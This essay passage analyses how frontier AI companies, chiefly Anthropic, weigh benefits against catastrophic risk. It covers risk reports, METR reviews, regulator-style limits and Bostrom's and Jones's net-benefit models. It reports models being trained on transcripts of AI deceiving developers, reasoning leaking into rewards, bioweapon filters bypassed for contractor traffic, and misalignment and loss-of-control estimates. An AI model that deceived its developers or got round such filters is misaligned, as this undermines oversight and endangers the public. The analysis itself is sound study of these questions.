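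*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most established safety-critical industries check residual risk against criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use many different baselines. Such a check is firmer than a comparison with the risk others already pose. A regulator that set a limit of this kind for the five companies would have to apply it to their combined risk. If it instead allowed each company a marginal risk of up to 1%, all five would pass, each with a marginal risk of zero.

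## Where the AI companies' safety frameworks put benefits

A company that writes its own frontier safety framework also decides whether benefits can justify a risk. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable, and it considered benefits only when it wrote the rules. It now publishes risk reports in which it estimates the risks and then judges whether the benefits justify them. OpenAI's acceptance rule for regulators mentions only risk, as does the European Union's Code of Practice. Microsoft asks for both a tolerable risk and a net benefit.

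### Anthropic's promise of acceptable risk

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of the old policy, the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It listed dangerous capabilities and matched them to safeguards, rather than putting a number on "acceptable". For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft. If tests could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it.

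Anthropic says it weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it set its standards, and that it wanted safeguards proportionate to the risk, so that they would not hinder progress unnecessarily. HSE and the NRC treat benefits in much the same way when they set a limit. Someone applying Anthropic's policy to a new model had to find out what the model could do and whether the safeguards worked, but did not have to estimate the model's benefits.

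Anthropic did consider one narrower kind of benefit, which is better defence against attacks. In explaining its threshold for weapons, it wrote that the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, partly because the same skills might help defenders enough to make stricter safeguards unnecessary. These considerations belong in a risk estimate because they compare attacks prevented with attacks caused.

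The old policy's weakness was that Anthropic could rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and another four from February to May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. Most of the changes were small, but the one in February 2026 was large. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

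Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both complaints are fair, because a company that sets its own limit can usually find a reason to change it when a model gets close.

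### Risk first, then benefits

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model that Anthropic has released, and any internal model that it thinks poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. For these models, Anthropic must do four things in order:

1. Analyse the absolute risk that each threat still poses after safeguards.
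2. Assess the overall risk.
3. Explain whether it believes the benefits justify these risks and, if so, why.
4. Set out how it will go on monitoring and reducing them.

This order separates the risk claim from the net-benefit claim in the written report. A reader who is not interested in the benefits Anthropic claims can stop after the second step and still have a risk claim. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and also decide what the company will do. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

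The policy has very few rules for the third step. It doesn't specify which benefits count, who has to receive them, over what period, or how Anthropic should compare them with a small chance of a catastrophe. It also doesn't set a level of risk that no benefit could justify.

Anthropic proposes a stricter standard for the whole industry. Its policy includes a table of recommendations that the company believes would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if every frontier developer followed them. The recommendations are all about risk, so a developer could not meet them by citing benefits, such as diseases its model had helped to cure. Under one recommendation, if a model could help people with basic training make biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.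 Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge whether such arguments are good enough.

Anthropic wants a risk standard for all AI companies but uses a net-benefit test for itself in the meantime. These positions are consistent if, as the company argues, pausing alone would do little good.

### The benefits in the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, assessed four threats. It rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by Anthropic's own models and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk of help with new kinds of weapons, which might kill far more people than COVID-19 did, as low but with substantial uncertainty.

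Benefits first come up in the discussion of those new weapons, well before the section on benefits. Anthropic had software that blocked dangerous requests about known weapons, but had not yet extended it to everything that might help someone design a new one. The company said that doing so could slow useful research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of getting the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society.

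This is a legitimate use of benefits, because lost research is a drawback of the safeguard, like the lost production that a British operator may count under ALARP. Anthropic also left the risk at "low, with substantial uncertainty" instead of lowering it to reflect the research benefits, which made the risk easy to revisit. By July the company was promising to apply its stricter protections to more uses, including the most likely routes to new weapons.

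The main discussion of benefits comes near the end. Anthropic describes three kinds of good that it believes it can do only by having some of the world's most capable models:

- **Useful applications.** It puts extra effort into areas such as medicine, education and the life sciences. It gives charities discounts of 70 to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific databases and papers in the previous 28 days.
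- **Practical safety methods.** It develops ways to train, secure and monitor models cheaply enough for a competitive company to use, in the hope that other developers will copy them and that legislators will see them as realistic.
- **Information.** It tells the public and governments what its models can do, and thinks people take its warnings more seriously because it builds the models itself.

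Anthropic then concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because continuing keeps the company in a position to do these things. The two-sentence conclusion includes no estimate of the benefits, the expected harm, or the difference between them.

In this section, Anthropic counts only the good it does beyond what the rest of the industry would do anyway, so it avoids the mistake of the five interchangeable companies, which took credit for benefits their rivals would have provided.

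### The cost that Anthropic could not estimate

Just before describing the benefits of being at the frontier, Anthropic says its progress there may also do harm by helping other developers build powerful models sooner. Some of these developers may have weaker safeguards. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can also work out Anthropic's methods or benefit from the investment its success attracts.

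Anthropic does not know whether speeding up AI makes the world more or less dangerous. Faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of models, improve safeguards and pass laws. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and advanced AI may improve less abruptly if it arrives while computer chips are still fairly scarce. The company calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk.

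The effects of speeding up other companies are also a problem for the cost-benefit test. Suppose Anthropic's models directly cause 10 units of expected harm a year and its good works produce 60 units of benefit, for a net benefit of 50. If speeding up other companies does 100 units of harm, the total falls to −50, and if it does 100 units of good, the total rises to 150. Someone who cannot say which is closer to the truth does not know whether Anthropic passes the test.

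Anthropic wrote only that the answer was not obvious and that it would keep assessing the question. That doesn't justify treating the effect as zero and leaving it out of the sum, as a defender might do because its sign is unknown. Doing so would be right if Anthropic had looked at the arguments on each side and found them about equally strong.

A second gap lies between the benefits and the decision they are supposed to justify. The benefits come from Anthropic's position in the industry, while a decision usually concerns one model. If the company could hold back a risky model and stay at the frontier, it would keep nearly all the benefits on its list. Research ethicists would recognise this as the package deal. The August report supplied an example. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had a model that was noticeably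 better at many internal tasks, which it had not released and had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding and for generating data. Benefits on the company's list such as charity discounts and scientific databases have little to do with whether that internal use is wise.

### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which here means that a model pursues something its developers and reasonable people would object to. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company would probably limit any damage in time. None of the eight is about benefits, so removing every mention of what the models are good for would not weaken the argument.

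Anthropic's risk report discusses benefits in a later section, straight after a list of the company's own safety failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review by Mowshowitz, summarises both. One failure was that Anthropic had accidentally let some models' private reasoning influence their rewards in training, which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence of what a model is doing. Anthropic had also repeatedly trained models on transcripts of AI deceiving its developers, because its filters had failed unnoticed for several generations of models.

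By Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits are mostly these:

- Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos Preview model and gave it to selected defenders first.
- It has strong safeguards, and publishes information about its models and their risks.
- It refused to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- It supported some AI safety laws and opposed a federal law that would have overridden the states'.
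- It works on the character, alignment and welfare of its models, studies AI's effects on jobs, and supports especially useful applications.

Several items on this list are safeguards. Delaying Mythos Preview, for example, made it less likely that criminals would use the model. The risk estimate should already reflect that, so adding the delay to the benefits would count it twice.

Anthropic might answer that the benefit is the example it sets, since other companies may adopt its safeguards. That would be a separate benefit, and the company has some evidence for it. In February it noted that other developers and researchers had taken up several of its methods. But the measure of that benefit is how much safer the other companies have become, which strong safeguards at Anthropic do not show.

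In August, Anthropic again concluded that continued development passes a cost-benefit test, as it had in February, although it had raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, mostly because it had become less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also downgraded a safety verdict from its February report. For eleven months, traffic from contractors had bypassed the filters that block questions about biological weapons. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000.

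February's cost-benefit finding therefore relied on a risk estimate that Anthropic later considered too low. The finding may still be right, since large benefits could outweigh a slightly higher risk. But Anthropic has never said which risk rating would change the finding, so readers cannot tell whether a "moderate" rating would be enough or whether it would take a "high" one.

Anthropic wrote in February that the part of the report on benefits might become "more load-bearing if and when risks rise". That is a candid description of how a net-benefit test works, and it is also the main reason to worry about using one. A net-benefit test can let a company continue as its risk rises if it argues for greater benefits, whereas a limit on risk would eventually require it to stop.

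### How far apart the estimates are

In the August report, Anthropic estimated the chance that a well-funded group or government creates and uses a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that each group tries at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that the group then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20% per decade. Mowshowitz reports an overall range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and he thinks that even the top of this range is too low.

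If such a catastrophe cost the world $100 trillion, the expected loss would be between $500 million and $200 billion a year. A company whose models made the catastrophe a tenth more likely would add between $50 million and $20 billion a year to that loss. Benefits worth $1 billion a year would easily pass a cost-benefit test at the low end of that range but fail it badly at the high end.

The $100 trillion and the tenth are invented, and Anthropic believes its models added little to this particular risk. The estimates would also change if the groups' decisions depended on one another, as they probably do, since a government is more likely to start a weapons programme if it expects to succeed. But any honest version of the calculation would produce a similarly wide range. A company that declares the test passed must be assuming that the true risk is far below the top of that range, and outsiders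 need to examine that assumption.

### What the outside reviewers examined

The most thorough outside reviews of these reports come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and all of those reviews are about risk.

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Among other things, METR questioned how far readers could rely on a survey that Anthropic used as evidence, and objected that Anthropic had left out the dangers that could arise before AI automates research completely. For example, if AI lets a research team work three times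 as fast, dangerous models could arrive much sooner even though everyone on the team still has a job.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August section on misalignment. The three METR researchers described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

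Improvements that make Anthropic's models more useful may also remove the reason for thinking them safe, as with DeepMind's safety case for Gemini. Anthropic therefore cannot assume that next year's models will combine larger benefits with the low risk of its July models. Its case would be stronger if the low risk came from good safeguards, because those could stay in place as the models improved.

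Two further documents followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, or looks likely to, plausibly because of automation, and seems set to accelerate further. Anthropic had revised the wording on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers, saying it wanted to exclude cases where AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

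The second document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

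METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and people who fear a faster race have reason to welcome the removal. But it also means the public has to trust METR for much of the argument, although METR's assessment is much more credible than Anthropic's alone would be.

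### Nobody outside checked the benefits

METR's reviews each deal with a particular risk, and none covers the section on benefits. Anthropic's policy does not clearly require reviewers to examine that section. Under the policy, an external review must address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees with its key claims, and how to reduce the risks further. A reviewer could treat "our work passes a cost-benefit test" as a key claim and disagree with it, but does not have to.

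The policy also requires reviewers to have significant expertise in testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. That is the right background for judging whether a model could sabotage its developer, but it is less useful for estimating the value of a discount for charities or judging whether Anthropic's lobbying has made a good law more likely. An economist or a historian of regulation might be better at assessing those benefits.

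More of the report may get outside scrutiny in future. Anthropic must send a whole risk report to external reviewers if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, but each section must go to at least one of them, including the section on benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes that it had not asked for one for the August report and thinks it should for the next.

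For now, his own few paragraphs are the closest thing to an outside assessment of the benefits. He finds some merit in several of Anthropic's claims but thinks the company has fallen far short of what people had hoped. He responds to its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the costs with "They would think that." He sees both sides and thinks much depends on how Anthropic behaves later, when its position at the frontier matters most.

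That last point makes the benefits especially hard to check. A drug company can run a trial before it asks for approval, but much of the good that Anthropic expects to do would come in some future crisis, when it hopes to be the careful company with a leading model and influence with governments. Nobody can verify this in advance, and by the time the crisis comes, Anthropic will already have taken the risks.

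### Do benefits belong in a risk report?

Mowshowitz is not sure that the section belongs in the risk report, and his doubt is understandable. Readers open a risk report to learn about risks, but this one also has several pages on charity discounts and support for legislation. A busy journalist may remember only that the company passed its own test. The experiments on risk and benefit suggest that some readers will also see the models as less dangerous, though nobody has tested this with a 186-page report.

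Anthropic has better reasons than advertising for including benefits. It has to explain in the report why it carries on, and it can't do that by discussing risk alone. The company also believes that only a developer at the frontier can reduce the total risk from AI in some ways. If that is why it accepts the risks of its own models, leaving it out would hide the actual argument. Critics could point out that Anthropic's comparison of risks and benefits omits the effect of speeding up AI only because the company published both.

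The FDA's reviewers put benefits and risks in one document without much confusion, because each has its own row and its own evidence. Anthropic also separates the two, but it lacks comparable evidence for the benefits and a decision-maker with less at stake. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both work for the company whose survival at the frontier is the benefit in question. Their position contrasts with that of Anthropic's external reviewers, whom the company sensibly forbids to have a financial interest in it.

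### OpenAI, Microsoft and the others

By contrast, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a rule against deploying a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level, and that rule does not mention benefits. A model therefore has to meet the same condition however beneficial it might be.

This rule is cleaner than Anthropic's, but a lot depends on what "acceptable" means. A committee that wanted to release a very useful model could call a somewhat higher risk acceptable, so the benefits would affect the decision without anyone recording them. Outsiders could catch this if the acceptable level of risk were specific enough to check.

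Microsoft's February 2025 framework requires separate claims about risk and net benefit. Before the company deploys a model with one of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, staff must argue to senior executives that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The model must meet all three conditions. Large benefits therefore cannot justify releasing a model whose risk is still above medium, but a model with low or medium risk can be held back if its benefits don't outweigh that risk.

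Google DeepMind and Meta also mention benefits. When DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it said its response to a warning sign should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. Under the September 2025 version, a company body reviews a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. In its February 2025 framework, Meta endorses considering both benefits and risks in decisions about development and release. But under the same framework, Meta does not release a high-risk model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

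xAI chose limits that anyone with the right test can check. Under its framework of August 2025, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. The model's usefulness makes no difference to the score. However, a limit that ignores benefits is not necessarily a strict one. If a model answers 4% of such questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 25 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

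The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the limits that engineers use. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and otherwise have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. They also give the EU's AI Office their reasons, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer be valid. Benefits are not part of the rule, though companies may consider them when choosing the levels.

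| | Do benefits enter? | At what step? | Who decides? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Yes | Setting the thresholds and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Summaries of its assessments |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Yes | After the assessment of overall risk | The same two, sometimes with the board and the trust | Risk reports, with redactions |
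| OpenAI | Not in the acceptance rule | None | Company leaders, with advice from a safety committee | Its reasoning for major releases |
| Microsoft (2025) | Yes, as an extra condition | After safeguards have reduced the risk | Senior executives | The model's abilities, limits and risk level |
| Google DeepMind (2024–25) | Yes | Planning the response to a warning sign | A company governance body | Model cards and some safety reports |
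| Meta (2025) | Yes | Development and release decisions | A leadership team | Model cards and research papers |
| xAI (2025) | Not in its test limits | None | The company | Test results |
| EU Code of Practice | Not in the acceptance rule | None | The company, which gives the AI Office its reasons | Summaries, where needed |

Anthropic has signed the EU Code, so it works under two rules. Under the Code it has to find a model's risks acceptable, and under its own policy it considers whether the benefits justify them. The company says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. The two rules lead to the same decision as long as the risks are low. They would conflict if Anthropic found a model's risks too high for the Code but still believed that the world was better off with the company at the frontier. It could then release the model only outside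 Europe, but a catastrophe that began elsewhere might still reach Europe.

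## The case for deciding by net benefit

A company could have a model that fails a sensible risk limit and would still save more people than it killed. A regulator who enforced the limit would then be causing deaths. The argument for deciding by net benefit starts from cases like this:

1. Holding a system back can cost lives.
2. Every option, including doing nothing, therefore carries some risk.
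3. A rule that looks only at a system's own risk can forbid the option that would save the most people.
4. Whoever decides should therefore compare the expected good and harm of every option and choose the best.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth works well for many ordinary products, but is much harder to apply when a system might kill everyone.

### When caution costs lives

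Suppose the city bans any new dispatch system that misses more than five strokes a year. The AI system misses six, so the city keeps the old method, which misses nine. The AI system would also have saved forty lives a year by getting ambulances to patients faster.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives many real examples of precautions that create other risks. Under the strong form of the principle, governments should regulate any activity that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein objects that this "leads in no direction at all". A ban on nuclear power may make a country burn more coal, so the principle forbids both the reactors and the ban. Similarly, long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep them from getting good ones.

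In another of his examples, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells, which can contain more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks people overlook such effects partly because they mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. When a new drug kills a patient, people can identify who died, but they usually can't tell which patients died because the drug came a year late.

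He does not object to weaker forms of the principle, which say only that governments need not wait for proof of harm. HSE's and the NRC's limits are also milder than the strong form, since they allow some risk. But the third step of the argument applies to these limits too, because a limit fixed in advance will sometimes exclude a system that would have saved lives, as in Judge Williams's energy shortage.

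### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligent AI, considers the harm of delaying it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

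His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average remaining lifespan would rise to about 1,400 years.

The calculation works for any gamble of this form. Let V₁ be the value of going ahead if all goes well, *p* the chance that it goes badly and leaves nothing, and V₀ the value of holding back. Going ahead has the higher expected value when

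(1 − *p*)V₁ > V₀, or equivalently *p* < 1 − V₀/V₁

| Years of life if held back (V₀) | Years of life if it goes well (V₁) | Going ahead wins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 400 | 90% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |

In the middle row, if the chance of failure is 85%, going ahead gives an expected 60 years of life (15% of 400), which is more than 40. Someone deciding by net benefit could therefore go ahead with a system that will probably kill everyone.

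### How much risk Jones's model accepts

The economist Charles Jones reached much more cautious results in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), at least for monetary benefits. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from running the AI for one more year is then 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth), which is less than the 10% gain, so running it is worthwhile.

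As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected harm then equals the benefit. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same value. At 2 or more, extra consumption can improve a life only up to a limit.

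| Risk aversion | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on, and the accepted risk is zero in all three rows. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up".

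His second model has a single gamble at the start, and its cut-off comes from the same inequality, with utility in place of years of life. At a risk aversion of 2, society should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halved the death rate, the cut-off for 10% growth would rise to 29%. In this model, extra years of life don't have diminishing value as extra money does, and they are "in the same units" as the risk of dying. Bostrom's cut-offs are so high for the same reason, since his simplest model counts only years of life.

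Jones and Bostrom both state the risk openly. Someone who finds a one-in-three chance of extinction outrageous can find and dispute the assumption that produced it. The company representative who answered the councillor's question by citing forty saved lives gave her no risk estimate to examine.

Other people's summaries of the work can still omit the figure. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says Bostrom's idea is that superintelligence may be worth pursuing "even if there's a non-zero chance" that it kills the species. A reader might take this to mean 1%, but in Bostrom's simplest model superintelligence is worth pursuing at any risk up to 97%.

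### Can anyone estimate the chance of failure?

The law professor Daniel Farber writes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) that the likelihood of a catastrophe such as runaway AI is often difficult or impossible to quantify because nothing like it has happened before.

Sunstein takes a similar view in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can say what might happen but cannot assign probabilities to it. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. The economist Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises, which doesn't mean they know the odds.

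A defender of net benefit can answer that we don't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is below the cut-off, and almost every estimate is below 97%. One of the more alarming estimates is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development continues at full speed, and even that passes Bostrom's simplest test. The economist Li Gan uses this estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

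This is a good answer, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on V₁. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the cut-off would be 33%, and the 75% estimate would exceed it. No trial can test whether people will live for 1,400 years. The uncertainty about *p* matters less only because the argument now relies on an equally uncertain forecast of the benefits.

For monetary benefits, uncertainty about *p* still matters just as much. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction-level harm is almost equal to Jones's cut-off of 4.9%, so a small error in either figure could reverse the decision.

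### Losses with no upper bound

The inequality assumes that the worst outcome is worth zero. It could be worse than that if it destroyed something that the other side of the sum leaves out, such as the lives of later generations, or if survivors suffered terribly. If failure brings a loss of *L* instead of nothing, going ahead wins only when

*p* < (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ + *L*)

With V₀ at 40 and V₁ at 400, the cut-off is 90% when *L* is zero, 9% when *L* is 3,600, and 1% when *L* is 35,600. As *L* grows without limit, the cut-off falls towards zero. A decision-maker would then have to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, and no existing method can do this for AI.

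Treating the benefits as unlimited causes the opposite problem. In Jones's model, infinite consumption justifies any chance of extinction short of certainty if risk aversion is 1 or less. He finds this unappealing, and prefers models in which there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. At a risk aversion of 3, infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 2.6%. So evidence about AI hardly affects the decision once someone assumes an infinite loss, which means never going ahead, or an infinite benefit, which means nearly always going ahead.

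One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when people don't know the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly bear the worst outcomes of the other options. If AI could cure most diseases, people would care about the gains, so the second condition would not be met. Sunstein rejects maximin as a general rule because eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

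But he doesn't return to ordinary cost-benefit analysis either. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

### Waiting instead of refusing

A choice between now and never leaves out the option most advocates of caution have in mind, which is to go ahead later, when it is safer. Jones mentions this option at the end of his paper, and Bostrom spends most of his paper on it.

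If 1,000 people face a launch that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, launching now gives an expected 800 of them a very long life. Suppose a year of safety research would cut the risk by a tenth, to 18%. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, so the average remaining life is 40 years. After a year's wait, 975 people are left and about 800 of them can be expected to survive the launch, so waiting gains almost nothing.

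The 2.5% is too high for a short wait. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the population a year. At that rate, 992 people live through the wait and an expected 814 survive the launch, so waiting is clearly better. The gap narrows for longer waits, because people alive today will be older and more of them will die each year.

Bostrom does recommend some waiting, based on his more detailed models. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the actual system, so he would build the system quickly and then often pause for months or a few years before full deployment. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends long waits mainly when the risk starts very high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting adds little safety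 while people continue to die.

He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or computing power might pile up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. These are fair objections to a badly designed pause. They belong in the estimate of how much a pause would lower *p*, which might even rise if a careless developer took the lead during the pause.

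Gan estimates what a well-designed delay might achieve. In his scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. It can catch up on safety because its computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the original path, instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety.

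This plan delays each stage of development by at most a year. The chance of losing control falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in his main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Suppose that losing control means death for everyone, and put these figures into Bostrom's simplest calculation:

| Choice | Chance of failure | Expected years of life |
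|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 40 |
| Now, at full speed | 75% | 350 |
| A year later, after safety research | 8% | About 1,250 |

Going ahead now has a large net benefit compared with never going ahead. It is still a bad choice, because waiting a year is more than three times as good.

Gan bases his scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could both keep the danger below his limit and finish on time. So the table shows how much the choice of alternatives can matter, but it is little evidence of how much a real year of waiting would improve safety.

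### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the restriction to living people lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

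Including later generations can change the result substantially. Suppose their lives are worth another 10,000 on the scale used above, and that they will exist unless AI kills everyone. V₀ rises from 40 to 10,040 and V₁ from 400 to 10,400, so the cut-off falls from 90% to about 3.5%. The comparison with surgery also fails here, because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed superintelligence could also prevent every later generation from existing.

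In the other direction, Jones points out that if AI doubled the lifespan of everyone who will ever live, and we gave future lives as much weight as present ones, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking. But this again compares building AI with never building it. People born in 2200 would lose almost nothing if AI arrived ten years later, and would gain a great deal if the delay made them more likely to exist.

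Even people alive today have different interests. Bostrom's heart patient expects to live several months, while the average person in his model expects to live another 40 years, so the comparison with surgery suits a sick 85-year-old much better than a child. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour moving faster.

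Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for such caution in some of his models, but his typical adjustment would lower the simplest cut-off only from 97% to about 93%.

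The people making the decision may also have interests that differ from humanity's. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which he found worrying.

Competition may lead companies to take risks that they would all rather avoid. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. But if each would learn too slowly that its rival had stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. A company in such a race could correctly calculate that continuing is best for itself,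 but this wouldn't show that continuing is best for everyone else.

### When the worst loss is smaller than the benefit

A net benefit can sometimes be shown without a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a system brings a benefit of *G* whatever happens, and has a probability *p* of causing a loss of at most *L*. Its expected net benefit is then at least *G* − *pL*, which is positive for every possible *p* when *L* is smaller than *G*.

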